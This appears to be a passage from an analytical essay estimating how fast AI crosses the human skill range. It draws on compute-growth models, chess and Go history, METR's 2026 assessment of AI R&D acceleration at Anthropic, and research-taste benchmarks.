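| 1.5 OOMs | 2.9 years | 1.3 years | 0.9 years | 0.7 years |
| 4 OOMs | Never | 3.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.2 years |
| 5.6 OOMs | Never | 4.7 years | 2.1 years | 1.5 years |

Acceleration makes the exact width less important. The largest width is 3.7 times the smallest, but it takes only 2.3 times as long to cross if growth doubles each year. A slowdown makes the width more important. If growth halves every year, developers add only 1.7 OOMs in total, so they never cross a width of 4 OOMs.

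### Davidson's full model

Davidson's full model calculates the acceleration instead of assuming it. At each time step, it converts the effective compute of the largest training run into the share of cognitive tasks AI can do, then calculates how much faster research and the economy grow as a result. That growth determines the compute available in the next step. In the best-guess scenario, AI can do 20% of tasks at 10³² FLOP and all of them at 10³⁶, both with 2020 algorithms, so the effective FLOP gap is 4 OOMs.

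The model's account of automation comes from growth economics. If AI does half of all tasks, people can concentrate on the other half, and output doubles. If AI then does its half in unlimited quantity, output can increase by at most another factor of four, because the human half limits it. In general, when AI does a fraction x of the tasks, output is multiplied by between 1/(1 − x) and 1/(1 − x)³.

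| Share of tasks AI does | Smallest boost | Largest boost |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25-fold | 2-fold |
| 50% | 2-fold | 8-fold |
| 75% | 4-fold | 64-fold |

The exponent of 3 comes from Davidson's guess about how much unautomated tasks hold back the rest, which is based on economic data that Davidson calls only weakly relevant.

In the simple model without AI automation, crossing 4 OOMs takes 8 years. Adding more realistic limits on human research and investment raises that to 12 years, and adding AI automation cuts it to 5. Davidson then ran 10,000 simulations with inputs drawn at random from plausible ranges. The median crossing took about 3 years, with a tenth of the runs under 0.8 years and a tenth over 12.5. The median fell below 5 years partly because the simulations discarded cases in which AI could already do a noticeable share of paid work, which lowered the median gap to 3.3 OOMs.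 Some runs also assumed that research is easier to automate than other work.

Davidson's own median is also 3 years, with a 10% chance of less than 0.3 years and a 10% chance of more than 20. The wider spread allows for sudden jumps in ability that the model can't represent, and for delays such as collecting data and deploying new systems.

The result depended most on the compute required for AI that can do everything, and second most on the size of the gap. When Astral Codex Ten changed the inputs, the dates moved easily, but research still sped up sharply unless one of two inputs was set to an extreme value. One input sets how much is lost when many researchers work in parallel, and the other sets how far unautomated tasks hold up the rest. The extreme values might still be right, since nobody has ever added 100 million researchers to a field whose progress depends on chips and on training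 runs that last months.

These results cover all cognitive work. AI can go from novice to champion faster or slower in a single skill, depending on the skill's compute width and on how much affordable compute has already grown by the time AI reaches novice level.

### The record in chess and Go

In games, programs took far longer to cross the human range than any column of the tables suggests. In chess they went from beginner to superhuman play in about 49 years. The first Go program dates from 1968. According to Grace, Go programs were better than human beginners by 1987 and passed the best human in 2017, more than 30 years later. The starting date is rough because early programs didn't enter tournaments and have no ratings.

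Cheaper hardware explains part of the progress in chess. If FLOP per dollar doubled every 2.5 years, it doubled about 20 times in 49 years. Grace reported gains of 30 to 60 Elo per doubling for chess programs, so 20 doublings would add 600 to 1,200 Elo. Beginners and champions are about 2,000 Elo apart, so the rest must have come from better programs and bigger budgets.

Go shows more clearly why calendar time is a poor measure of width. On the same assumption, hardware became 3.6 OOMs cheaper in 30 years, more than the 1.5 to 3 OOMs of training compute that separate an intermediate amateur from the champion. But the early programs were not neural networks that improved with training, and much of the 30 years went into finding a method that could turn compute into skill.

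Once DeepMind had the method, the crossing took about a day. By Greenblatt's reading, AlphaGo Zero went from the level of the 1,000th-best human to above the best between hours 15 and 40 of its run. The basic formula does not apply, because DeepMind could already afford the compute for champion level when it started. With fixed hardware, compute grows in proportion to time, and the crossing time is

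T = t × (1 − 10^(−W))

where t is the time at which the run reaches champion level and W is the single-run width. With t = 40 hours and W = 0.43, T is 25 hours. With a width of 1.5 OOMs it would be 39 hours. However wide the range is, the crossing can't take longer than the run itself.

A project that starts far below the affordable budget can therefore cross the human range quickly even when the field's overall compute is growing slowly. OpenAI's Dota 2 compute grew by 1.8 OOMs in the ten months between beating semi-professionals and beating the world champions, or 2.2 OOMs a year. Reinforcement-learning compute for reasoning models also grew quickly in 2024 and 2025. If o1 used ten times as much as o1-preview, as o3 did compared with o1, OpenAI increased it 100-fold in about seven months, or 3.4 OOMs a year. That pace can last only until reinforcement learning takes up a large part of the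 budget, after which the basic formula applies again.

### How many models land inside the range

Users and regulators see a series of released models instead of a smooth curve. The average number of models that land inside the human range is

Number of models = width / (growth per year × years between releases)

If a new model is released every six months and compute grows by 1.2 OOMs a year, about seven models fall within a 4-OOM range and two or three within a 1.5-OOM range. At 6 OOMs a year, each release is 3 OOMs ahead of the last, so a 1.5-OOM range has only an even chance of containing any model, and AI could go from below novice level to above champion level in one release.

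Jumps between releases can also be uneven. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, estimated that the length of task a model can complete half the time grew from about 12 hours to 87, or 2.9 doublings, in the two months after Claude Opus 4.6. If each OOM of compute makes tasks five times longer, this growth equals about 1.2 OOMs, a full year's growth at Greenblatt's rate. The 87 hours was converted from the Epoch Capabilities Index, not measured directly, and one large jump doesn't establish a faster trend.

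The length of a training run also sets a minimum crossing time. If the champion-level model takes three or four months to train, a crossing time of three months in the table is too short unless the developer started training that model before finishing the novice-level one.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence that growth has sped up is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The comparison period was March 2024 to October 2025, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

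*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the investigators spent 11 weeks examining internal performance data, compute and staffing records, surveys and about 15 interviews. The speed-up ranged from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how they analyzed the benchmarks, and was 1.4-fold when they included other companies' models. They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the current speed-up.

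If benchmark progress is proportional to OOMs of effective compute, and the old pace was 1.2 OOMs a year, these multipliers change the time needed to cross a 4-OOM width as follows.

| Speed-up | OOMs per year | Time to cross 4 OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1-fold | 1.3 | 3.0 years |
| 1.4-fold | 1.7 | 2.4 years |
| 2-fold | 2.4 | 1.7 years |
| 2.9-fold | 3.5 | 1.1 years |

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated that a doubling means researchers must improve algorithms 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. Training compute grew no faster than before, so the whole increase has to come from algorithms. If algorithms supplied a fraction s of the earlier growth, the required speedup is 1 + 1/s, and Cotra's figure corresponds to s between two-thirds and a half. With the share of about 35% in the growth table, the speedup would be 3.8 times.

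Research also needs chips for experiments. Cotra assumes labor and experiment compute matter equally, so progress grows with the square root of labor when compute is unchanged. To allow for other causes of the speed-up, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times for algorithms, which requires 4 to 9 times as much effective labor. New ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises the estimate to about 10 times. Anthropic employees informally put their own speed-up at about 12 times.

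Under Cotra's square-root assumption, a hundredfold increase in research labor speeds up algorithmic progress only tenfold unless the company also gets more chips, so experiments are a serious limit. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating over the next year, but it studied a company whose supply of chips was still growing.

#### One step up or continuing acceleration

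Cotra argues that the speed-up could compound, because better models speed up the researchers who build the next ones. If the rate starts at 2.4 OOMs a year and doubles annually, AI would cross 4 OOMs in 1.1 years. If the rate instead rises once to 2.4 and stays there, the crossing takes 1.7 years.

nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread of short posts, added a comment after METR's assessment that favors a single step. The best scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models appeared, but that speed-up came from OpenAI's models alone. Anthropic's models had a similar break in late 2025. Each company has therefore sped up once, by about the same factor, and Anthropic's break might be the gains from large-scale reinforcement learning arriving a year later. Few people credited coding assistants for OpenAI's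 break, since the assistants of 2024 were too weak.

The smaller 1.4-fold figure for all companies fits this explanation. METR's attribution to AI assistance counts against it, but the company removed most of the evidence behind that attribution before publication, and METR says much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations. METR also thinks other factors played a larger role in late 2025, when the break began. Another year of results should separate the two explanations, because reinforcement learning can't keep growing faster than total compute, while a compounding effect would keep raising the rate.

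### Crossing the human range in research skill

The AI Futures Project's model explicitly includes the feedback loop between research skill and effective compute. Its key variable is research taste, roughly how much a researcher learns from each experiment. As effective compute grows, the AI's taste rises through the human distribution, so it learns more from the same experiments. Algorithms then improve faster, which raises effective compute again. The model puts top researchers' taste at about 3.7 times the median.

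Greenblatt estimates that the median researcher at an AI company and its best few are about 2.5 OOMs apart. AI would take 2.1 years to cross this gap at 1.2 OOMs a year, and about one year at 2.4 OOMs a year.

*TasteVal* is a separate check because it measures taste directly, as the compute an expert needs to reach a given score divided by the compute a model needs to reach it. A model that matches the expert with half the compute has a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) against the best expert attempt on each task, at about a thirtieth of the cost.

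The multiplier of the best models doubled about every 14 months from 2023 to December 2025, and has doubled about every 3 months since then. A factor of 3.7 is 1.9 doublings, so the step from median to top researcher takes 26 months at the old pace, close to the 2.1 years from the compute formula, and 6 months at the new one. The new pace is about twice as fast as the formula gives, even with METR's doubling.

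However, the recent speed-up depends on the measure. Final scores on the same tasks doubled every 14.6 months, with no break in the trend. The models got much better at reaching a given score with little compute, but they did not suddenly get better at reaching high scores. If compute for experiments limits research, the first kind of progress matters more. Under Cotra's square-root assumption, a multiplier of 2.3 speeds up algorithms by about 1.5 times, and the lower end of the confidence interval gives only 1.07 times.

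*TasteVal* also gives every participant a fixed research problem, so it doesn't test the skill of choosing a problem worth working on. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark comes closer to that skill. It contains 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, and the test is to pick the proposal in each pair that experienced researchers prefer. Human researchers agree with the benchmark's answers an estimated 77% of the time, and guessing would give 50%, which leaves little room to tell a novice from an expert. The crossing times of 26 and 6 months cover only designing and interpreting experiments, and AI could take more or less time to cross the human range in choosing projects.
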